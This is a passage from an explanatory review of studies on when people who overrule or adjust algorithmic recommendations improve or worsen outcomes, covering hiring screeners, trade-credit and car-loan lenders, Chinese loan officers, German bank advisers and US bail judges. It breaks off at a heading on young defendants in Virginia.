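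The study doesn't show that employers should remove all discretion, and Hoffman and colleagues don't argue that they should. They suggest limiting it for the managers who make the most exceptions, giving managers more feedback on their hires, or tying pay more closely to results. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of well-informed ones, and that private information may matter more in skilled jobs or where people work in teams. ERE's article on the early draft quotes the researchers as saying flatly that managers use discretion because they are biased or have poor judgement. In the abstract published in 2018, Hoffman and colleagues write more carefully that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information."

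Managers would still have discretion if exceptions were banned. With 48 greens among 100 applicants and 19 jobs to fill, a manager who hired only greens would still have to choose 19 of the 48. The exception rate doesn't measure how well managers make that choice.

### An algorithm that overruled the screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment that let an algorithm overrule people. At a large company hiring software engineers, human screeners normally read the résumés and decided whom to interview. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm used only the résumé, so it had no information that the screeners lacked.

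Of about 40,000 applicants, the algorithm gave some 800 at least a 10% chance of an offer. The experiment randomly assigned each of these either to an automatic interview or to the normal human screening. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment. Screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and the automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected.

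Those extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than candidates recommended by both the algorithm and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no previous job in the field.

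The experiment compares two ways of screening and doesn't measure overrides, because the screeners in the comparison group never saw the algorithm's choice. A side exercise comes closer to measuring them. For candidates with an automatic interview, the company told screeners that the algorithm had picked the person and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases where the candidate hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% when screeners judged similar candidates without knowing the algorithm's choice. The interviews went ahead even when screeners disagreed, so Cowgill could see how all of these candidates performed and avoid selective labels.

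The screeners also rated each candidate from 1 to 5. On their own, the ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but they added nothing to the prediction once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. A screener who relied on such ratings to overrule the algorithm would have had no useful information that the algorithm lacked, which is not very surprising because both were reading the same résumé. The result covers only applicants whom the algorithm already favoured, and it might be different for a manager who had met the candidate.

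### AI interviews

More recent systems collect new information about applicants as well as scoring their résumés. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the authors. Its software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives recruiters a report with a rating for each skill. Recruiters then draw up a shortlist, and a hiring manager who hasn't seen the report interviews the people on it.

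In the first experiment, all 1,108 candidates had done the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. Of the candidates shortlisted with a report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without one. The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job to a process that began with the AI interview or to ordinary résumé screening. In the final interview, 54% of finalists from the AI process passed, compared with 34% of those from résumé screening. These gaps are large but uncertain, because the first experiment had only 140 finalists and the second only 70. In the second, the raw difference could plausibly be due to chance, though it was statistically significant after adjustment for candidates' characteristics. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview didn't complete it, and the researchers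 had no data on how anyone performed in the job.

Like Cowgill's, these experiments compare ways of screening. Recruiters had discretion in every group, so the results show what the AI interview adds to a recruiter's judgment but not whether that judgment improves on the AI alone. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the content of the report from how recruiters responded to it. In the second experiment, the software passed 287 candidates and recruiters had 35 places on the shortlist to fill. A third group, in which the 35 highest-scoring candidates went straight to the hiring manager, would have provided an algorithm-only benchmark.

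Two other studies also do not test whether overruling an algorithm improves hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, but human recruiters made the decision in every group. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tracked applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than recruiters' assessments did. This is a reason to doubt recruiters who disagree with such a system, but the study compared separate assessments, not decisions to overrule.

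### Recruiters who see an AI's ranking

Most studies in which the person choosing sees an AI's recommendation have taken place outside real hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the experiment can measure how far people follow a biased recommendation but not whether their overrides lead to better workers.

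Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains why overrides could get worse as the algorithm improves. In his model, a more accurate AI gives recruiters less reason to pay attention, so they put in less effort and may miss errors they would otherwise have caught. A better algorithm can therefore lead to worse decisions overall. To test this prediction, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality.

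To measure overrides in real hiring, researchers need records of the rankings recruiters saw, the choices they made and how the new workers turned out, but employers rarely share these. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the experiment with simulated AI, told HRD in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

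## Loan officers and financial advisers who adjust a model's output

Lenders usually know what their model recommended and whether the borrower paid, so researchers can study overrides more directly in lending than in hiring. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that made it easier for some lenders to override a credit model.

### A slider for trade credit

The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods after delivery, which is known as trade credit. They charged no interest, so their main decision was how much each customer could owe. All 428 suppliers used Credit2B, a platform that pools their payment records. It scores each customer from 0 to 100 with a neural network trained to predict late payment. To recommend a credit limit, the platform calculates how much credit the supplier should give a customer with a perfect score, then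 reduces that amount according to the customer's actual score.

At the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider on each customer's page. It started at the recommended limit, and they could drag it towards "Conservative" to lower the limit or "Aggressive" to raise it. They were told by email and in a webinar to adjust the limit when they had information that the model lacked. The other suppliers saw the same page as before, and neither group knew about the experiment.

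Both groups already had some discretion. Before the slider, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average. Some firms required staff to follow the recommendation, while others allowed exceptions, sometimes only with a senior manager's approval. Staff often needed a credit report to approve a loan, and the slider changed the limit shown on the report, so an override no longer conflicted with the paperwork.

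The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and has no algorithm-only group. Costello and colleagues also checked the nearest equivalent, suppliers who had previously departed from the recommendations by less than 10% on average, and report similar results for them.

Credit2B didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from what customers owed. The average gap between that amount and the recommended limit grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending didn't change detectably. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

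The share of credit that went from current to overdue then fell by 13% more in the slider group. Suppliers in this group also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Their customers' average Experian credit score, which doesn't depend on Credit2B's lending data, rose by two to three points more.

This result seems to support the overrides, though part of the improvement could be an ordinary rebound. The researchers fixed each supplier's mix of customers as it stood in December and tracked how that mix did in January and February, so a supplier scores well if the customers it favoured in December improved afterwards. The slider group had just moved credit towards low scorers, and customers who are doing badly often recover whoever lends to them.

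The improvement was concentrated among private firms without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with accounts. This fits the idea that people add most where the model has the least information.

Results were worse for customers with many suppliers, where suppliers presumably had to compete. Late payment among these customers rose relative to the control group, although the estimate is imprecise. But sales orders also grew by 0.68 log points more for suppliers with the slider, roughly doubling relative to the control group. If suppliers knowingly accepted late payment to win sales, the late-payment measure leaves out a benefit of their discretion, because suppliers earn their money on the goods.

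The estimated increase in orders is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a few per cent to well over a tripling. It comes largely from customers' projections, and the data don't show which customers placed the orders. Such a large increase is also hard to reconcile with flat total lending, since trade credit exists to finance sales.

### Was it private information?

Costello and colleagues argue that suppliers used the slider to act on private information. Suppliers wrote a comment about the customer in 18% of cases with large departures from the model, compared with 6% of cases with small ones. One comment reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer," which payment records would not show until the payments stopped.

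In *Technology is changing lending* (2020), Sutherland questions this interpretation. Soft information should build up over years of dealing with a customer, but the extra departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers. The gap grew by 23 percentage points for newer relationships and by about 9 for older ones. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers carefully, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after the fact, from conversations with lenders, and their original theory predicted the opposite.

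Sutherland also points out that the departures appear larger for public companies than for private ones, even though public companies publish accounts, which leaves suppliers less to discover. This objection is weaker because the estimate for public companies rests on fewer than 1,700 observations and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

Two other possible explanations are salience and the peculiarities of trade credit. A new control on the screen, announced by email and a banner, may have made suppliers think harder about credit limits, and perhaps chase late payers too. Costello and colleagues can't rule out a change in monitoring. They asked some suppliers about staffing and incentives, and the seven who replied reported no changes. In trade credit, a supplier may raise a limit because it knows that a customer is about to order more. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't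 help much in predicting whether the customer will pay.

Because the slider was randomly assigned, the experiment still shows that it changed lending, whatever the reason. The explanation matters to a firm deciding whether to copy the slider. If it worked by making lenders pay more attention, a reminder to review credit limits might have worked as well as the authority to change them. The experiment followed lending for only three months after the launch, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

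### Human and machine underwriters in car loans

In a much larger experiment, the algorithm did better than human underwriters. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. After introducing an automated underwriting system in 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to the system or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

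Loans underwritten by people earned an average profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2% increase). The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (a 6.8% reduction) and had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, according to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*. People did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. The machine's profit advantage was about 4 percentage points among applicants in the lowest quarter of credit scores, compared with 2 in the highest quarter. Jansen and colleagues define a loan as complex if its outcome is hard to predict, as it may be when the borrower has a short credit history or a low income.

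Conflicting incentives also played a part. Lenders competed for these loans, and this lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter keen to win business could avoid both by offering a risky borrower a good rate on a loan just under 125%. Underwriters' loans in that range did go to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans there had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage had grown to 7.5 points.

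These averages cover only loans that went ahead. A lender that charges more may make fewer loans, so higher profit per loan may not mean higher total profit. The loans that people made just under the cutoff were still profitable on average, so an underwriter who wins more of them by cutting the rate could benefit the firm if it has spare money to lend.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't test overrides, because the human underwriters made their own decisions instead of reviewing the machine's. An underwriter who does worse than the machine across 1,000 loans might still know something about 30 of them that should change the decision. But an underwriter who cuts rates to win business could also use overrides to cut them.

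### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small business owners in Zhejiang province made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 of the loans these officers approved in 2024.

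After regulators capped interest rates, the AI could no longer offset a borrower's risk by charging more, and it turned down so many applicants that the business couldn't grow. The company brought people back for this reason, not because the AI predicted badly.

The AI uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or denial and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer and the employee who handled the application then meet the applicant online for about half an hour, and the officer makes the decision. Officers approved larger loans than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with 127,000), at lower rates (14.5% compared with 18.2%) and for about eight months longer. The AI had recommended denying 60.9% of the loans they approved.

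To estimate what an officer contributed, Chen and colleagues subtract the profit the loan would have made on the AI's terms from the profit it actually made:

$$\text{contribution} = 100 \times \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{estimated profit on the AI's terms}}{\text{amount lent}}.$$

In their worked example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year. The lender's profit, with payments discounted to present value, was 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's credit line was half the size, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn and repaid half as much at the AI's higher rate, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

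The officers' average contribution across all the loans was −0.495%, and the median was 0.02%. They added profit on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained.

### Problems with the benchmark

The average of −0.495% doesn't show that the company would have done better by following the AI. For three loans in five, the AI recommended denial, so following it would have meant making no loan. For these cases, the calculation compares the officer's loan with a hypothetical loan to the same borrower on the terms the AI attached to its denial. If the worked example had been one of them, the officer's decision would have earned the company 5,933 yuan, compared with nothing under the AI's recommendation, but the formula would have counted less than half of that as a gain from the officer's decision.

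Chen and colleagues point out that the company could have lent the money to someone else, so they repeat the analysis using the average rate on the previous month's loans. Their conclusions about what helps and harms officers barely change. But the company had brought officers back because it was turning away too many borrowers, so it's not obvious that other suitable borrowers were waiting.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a set of slides discussing the paper, Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up with the larger payments, then under that assumption the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so the calculation attributes only part of the loss to the officer. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of default changes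 with the size, rate and term of a loan, then predicting the chance of default on the AI's terms.

Liu also points to a selective labels problem, because the data leave out applicants whom the AI would have accepted but an officer rejected. He asks for at least a count of these rejections. If they make up less than 5% of cases, he thinks the concern is small, but at 20% to 30% he thinks the findings would need stronger caveats.

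### What helped and harmed the officers' decisions

Chen and colleagues focus more on when officers add value than on how much they add on average. They read the comments officers wrote to justify each decision, which gave them an unusually direct view of soft information. One officer wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." A record of lawsuits might count against an applicant, but not if he is the one suing.

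| Circumstance | Difference in officer's contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| *Soft information* | |
| Comment mentions support from family | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Comment is unusually long | +0.52 |
| Comment covers suppliers or customers | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| *Incentives and personal ties* | |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 |
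| Officer's rate is no higher than the sales employee suggested | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.70 |
| Approval comes in the last working hour on Friday | −0.63 |
| *Cognitive limits* | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.39 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | −0.68 |
| Approval comes in the half-hour before dinner | −0.37 |
| Approval comes in the busiest hours | −0.24 |

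The company pressured officers by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen in their meeting room. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had fallen behind approved weaker loans to catch up. The links with soft information, complexity and inexperience were generally stronger where officers had overruled a denial.

None of these factors explained more than about 2% of the variation between loans. The differences also don't measure judgment alone. Officers usually lent more than the AI recommended, and the formula credits them with the extra profit when a larger loan goes well. A factor associated with repayment will therefore tend to look as if it improved officers' decisions, and one associated with default will look as if it made them worse. For example, borrowers with loans elsewhere may be riskier however good the officer's judgment is, and a borrower whose family will help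 him pay is a better risk whether or not the officer considered that.

A change in the company's rules in July 2024 offers some further evidence on incentives. The new rules gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, soft information was more strongly linked to officers' contributions, while shared origins and Friday afternoons were no longer significantly linked to them. Pressure from colleagues still did harm. The harm from complex cases and tiredness grew, perhaps because officers were now trying to judge quality as well as get through their work. Other things may have changed between the two halves of the year, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

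### Advice that clients are willing to follow

Financial advisers, unlike loan officers, have to persuade a client before their recommendation takes effect. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of advice and clients' willingness to follow it separately, in a two-stage study at one of Germany's largest savings banks.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each judged ten past personal loans from a lending platform, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. They recommended whether a client should invest in each loan and earned ten euros if a randomly chosen recommendation proved right. The bankers could overrule the AI, and their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points below the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

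The break-even rule shows what this means for their overrides. If every disagreement counts as an override, then $r$ is 0.30 and the change in accuracy is −0.03, so

$$0.30\,(2q - 1) = -0.03,$$

which gives $q = 0.45$. The AI was wrong in about 45% of the cases where the bankers departed from it, so their overrides were slightly worse than a coin toss. That isn't surprising, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI did and had no chance to meet the borrower. They also saw only the AI's risk rating and not its recommendation, so they may not always have known that they were disagreeing with it.

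In the second stage, the researchers recruited customers at two branches and gave them real incentives to invest well. The analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer made decisions about ten loans, then received advice and could revise those decisions. One group got advice from the AI, and a second got it from a banker working with the AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers told them only about the banker.

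Bankers working with the AI and the AI alone gave equally accurate advice, with seven of ten recommendations correct in each case. Yet customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. The content of the advice doesn't explain the difference, because on the four loans where both sets of advice were identical, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without. The effect appeared mainly on riskier loans.

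Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew she had used an AI, so they probably weren't following it because they thought two advisers were better than one. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people followed the advice more because a banker's involvement increased their emotional trust in it.

Customers whose advice involved a banker also ended up with higher payoffs, by about 45% according to the researchers' estimate. This figure is based on the logarithm of payoffs, which gives great weight to cases where a customer lost nearly everything, so it doesn't mean these customers had 45% more money. They benefited because the advice was fairly good and they followed more of it. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would have cost these customers money if the advice had been bad.

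So giving bankers discretion improved clients' results without improving the advice. A banker who approved every AI recommendation would presumably have been just as persuasive, although the study didn't test that.

### Why the results differ

The suppliers who used the slider seem to have improved on a model, while the car lender's underwriters did worse than one. These results are compatible because only the suppliers were adjusting a model's output. The suppliers also had better sources of private information. A supplier deals with its customers month after month and hears trade gossip, whereas the car lender got its applications through dealers. The German bankers had no private information about the borrowers, and their overrides didn't help.

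The findings on loan complexity are harder to reconcile. In both lending experiments, the largest differences were on difficult loans, but human judgment helped with these in the trade-credit experiment and hurt in the car-loan experiment. A likely reason is that the trade-credit model had little data on small private firms, and the suppliers could fill the gap. When a car-loan applicant has a short credit history, an underwriter with no other source of information can only guess at what is missing. Other loans are difficult because there are many facts to weigh together, which suits a model. The Zhejiang officers show both patterns, doing better when they had learned something new and worse when the borrower had debts elsewhere.

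Incentives affect both how people use their discretion and how researchers should evaluate it. Suppliers, car-loan underwriters and the Zhejiang officers all had reasons to relax their terms to win business. A supplier's extra sales may justify some late payment. The Zhejiang company also wanted more loans, but its officers' contribution fell when they were hurrying to catch up with colleagues. A study that counts only defaults would not distinguish between these two cases.

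The last difference is the quality of the model, including the rule that turns its predictions into decisions. The Zhejiang AI may have predicted defaults well and still denied too many loans for a company that wanted to grow under a cap on interest rates. Officers who overruled its denials were partly correcting that rule, so the fair comparison is with the same AI using a looser rule. Suppliers and loan officers had also typed much of their soft information into comment fields, and a model that used those comments would leave them less to add.

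## Judges who depart from risk scores

Bail judges, like lenders, have to predict how someone will behave. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a deposit (*money bail*) or order detention. A defendant who can't raise the deposit stays in jail, so setting bail high can have the same effect as ordering detention.

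A pretrial risk score predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again if the judge releases him. Some of these tools are very simple; the Public Safety Assessment, used in the Dane County trial, adds up points for nine facts about age and criminal history. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes a prediction, which ranks defendants by risk, from a recommendation, which also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. One court could recommend release for half of its defendants while another, using the same scores, recommends it for nearly all.

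Much of the optimism about risk tools comes from the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm greatly reduced crime or jailing. The simulation assumed that courts would follow every one of the algorithm's decisions. In practice judges can override them, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) pointed out in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that a risk tool's effect depends on how judges use it.

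### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) studied judges who did see a risk score. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

For each defendant, the judge got a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only when the score for a new arrest was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally based their decisions on this report and made them before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

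The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm recommended detaining about 160, and judges released roughly 85 of them. It recommended releasing the other 840, and judges detained roughly 100 of them. The judges therefore detained about as many people as the algorithm recommended, but it had recommended releasing more than half of the people they detained.

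Some of these overrides may have been accidental, because Angelova and colleagues count defendants who never paid bail as detained, even if the judge had expected them to pay.

### A benchmark for each judge

To separate bad predictions from a preference for leniency, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If judge $j$ releases a share $R_j$ of defendants, the effect of her discretion is

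$$\Delta_j = M_j - A(R_j),$$

where $M_j$ is the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people she released. $A(R_j)$ is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to jail fewer people gets a $\Delta_j$ of zero, however many recommendations she overrides. If she ranks defendants worse than the algorithm does, $\Delta_j$ is positive.

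Court records show the judge's misconduct rate, $M_j$, but not the rate the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, $A(R_j)$, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. Other judges' decisions help solve this selective labels problem. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned almost at random among judges with similar shifts. The algorithm-only rule releases everyone below some score, so its misconduct rate is the average risk of everyone below that score.

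In a hypothetical example, judges who release 80% of defendants below a given risk score see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. If the trend continues, the algorithm would see 14%, because it would release all of them. Repeating this calculation for a range of scores gives a benchmark for every release rate, and so for every judge.

The main assumption is that the trend continues. It could fail if the most lenient judges were also unusually good at spotting risk, because their low misconduct rates would then make everyone below the cutoff look safer than they are. But many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the trend needs to be extended only a short way. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and assumed nothing about how the remaining defendants would behave, they still found that at least 87% of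 judges did worse than the algorithm. Without using the random assignment of cases, they could have narrowed the share only to between 0% and 98%.

### Worse than a lottery

Their main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. For a judge who releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, that is about 20 more people who miss court or get arrested again.

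The 90% estimate is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to one in five. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which judges beat it. Still, the differences between judges weren't just luck. Estimates from the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the second half, after adjusting for noise.

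Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a lottery. Defendants released at random would have average risk, whatever share of defendants the court released, and the researchers put their average misconduct rate at 14.7%. They estimate that for 69% of judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants was higher than this, so those judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a plausible range from about 40% to nearly all judges.

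Judges who followed four recommendations in five could still do worse than a lottery, partly because the algorithm was only slightly better than a lottery itself. At a release rate a little over 80%, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 13.8%, less than a percentage point below the lottery's, so relatively few bad overrides could eliminate its advantage.

The estimates also imply that the judges tended to jail the wrong people. Among the 83% of defendants who were free before trial, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. For the average across all defendants to be 14.7%, the jailed defendants would need a rate of about 9% if released. That figure is very rough, because the uncertainty in the 14.7% gives a range from zero to about 20%. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. It would raise the number of incidents, from about 132 to 147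 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

### Did the judges have other goals?

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have a goal other than preventing misconduct, such as keeping a parent at home. Angelova and colleagues first respond that the law in this city doesn't allow judges to pursue such goals. Bail judges there may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they are explicitly told so.

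Judges may have had different goals from the one the researchers first assumed, so the researchers also checked whether the result held under other goals. To allow for judges who cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The researchers also compared decisions within groups of similar defendants, so that being more lenient towards some groups than others would not count against judges. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group they tried, whether they divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

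Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

The checks can't test for goals that depend on facts missing from the data. For example, a judge who releases people who care for small children, whatever their race, age or charge, would still look like a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues say that one can then conclude only that she did worse at her job as the law defines it.

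### What the better judges did differently

The researchers separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. The defendant misconduct rate averaged 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's for the first group and 1.5 points below it for the high-skill group.

Police work was the only background that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Gender, race and political party made no detectable difference. High-skill judges were no more experienced than other judges, and they overrode the risk scores no less often.

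To test whether private information explained the gap, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The model captures a judge's habits, such as being stricter with people on parole. They then estimated how each group would have done by sticking to its habits. Both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, so the other information they responded to was useful. The low-skill judges would have improved just by being more consistent, since they did worse than the model of their behaviour.

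High-skill and low-skill judges differed partly in how they used the rest of the report. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whom the pretrial officer had flagged with an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. But adding the facts in the report to the model explained almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage, so it is still unclear what those judges were noticing.

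At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to require drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the high-skill judges' results may come partly from the conditions they set, and not only from noticing which defendants to release. An algorithm that recommends only release or detention couldn't match the effect of those conditions by predicting better.

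Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what they consider when setting money bail. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less on demographics, especially race.

### Overreacting to a shocking case

Judges occasionally hear a case in which someone already free before trial is charged with homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower than before, returning to normal by the fourth shift. Such a case provides very little information about the next defendant, and another judge had usually made the original release decision.

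The drop came from the low-skill judges, whose release rates fell by 5.6 points, while those of high-skill judges barely changed. It was also concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the additional people in jail.

If the shocking case had taught judges something about risk, misconduct among the people they released should have fallen. It fell by only 0.1 points, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful reduction. The judges' quick return to normal is better evidence that they were overreacting. Albright suggests that they may also have feared blame, since a judge who releases someone after a notorious crime may expect more of it if things go wrong. Such a judge could override a recommendation without changing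 her mind about the defendant.

### Blame and the Kentucky recommendations

Albright used a change in Kentucky law to test whether recommendations affect judges in this way. The state already had a risk tool that labelled defendants low, moderate or high risk, and court officers could tell the judge the label by telephone. From June 2011, the law also recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without any requirement to pay, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

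The law did not change the tool's calculations, so a judge who already knew a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about him from the recommendation. If recommendations influence judges only by conveying predictions, the law should not have changed her decisions.

In Albright's model, the judge also considers her reputation. If she sets money bail, there is a probability $P_d$ that the defendant stays in jail, at a cost $c_d$ to the judge. If she doesn't, there is a probability $P_m$ that he misses court or commits a crime, at a cost $c_m$, because the public will think she made a mistake. She sets money bail when

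$$P_d\,c_d < P_m\,c_m.$$

Suppose that $P_d$ is 50% and $c_d$ is 3, so money bail has an expected cost of 1.5. If $P_m$ is 20% and $c_m$ is 10, leniency has an expected cost of 2, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency. The judge still thinks $P_m$ is 20%, but if the defendant commits a crime, she can say that she followed the state's advice. She would get less of the blame, so $c_m$ falls to 6. Leniency now has an expected cost of 1.2, and she releases him without money bail.

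The data cover about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. After the law changed, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a baseline of 31%. This estimate may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk label, which some judges may have ignored before.

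Albright therefore looked at the cutoffs between risk levels. Scores ran from 0 to 24, with 13 counting as moderate and 14 as high. Before the law, defendants just below this cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because judges heard a milder label. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% lenient bail rate for defendants who scored 14.

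Defendants on both sides of the cutoff between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the label from that of the recommendation. After the law changed, the label alone made a difference of 9.9 points at this cutoff, only 2 points more than before. This suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

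This is strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but it doesn't show that blame is the reason. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. In a later abstract of the paper, Albright writes more generally of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" and affecting preferences.

The study measures what judges decided but not how defendants then behaved, so it can't show whether the overrides were good decisions. Even after the increase, judges set money bail for more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did.

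Elections provide another test of how public scrutiny affects overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The temporary drop in lenient overrides hardly changed misconduct rates. The judges may simply have been avoiding releases that an opponent could use against them.

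### Young defendants in Virginia

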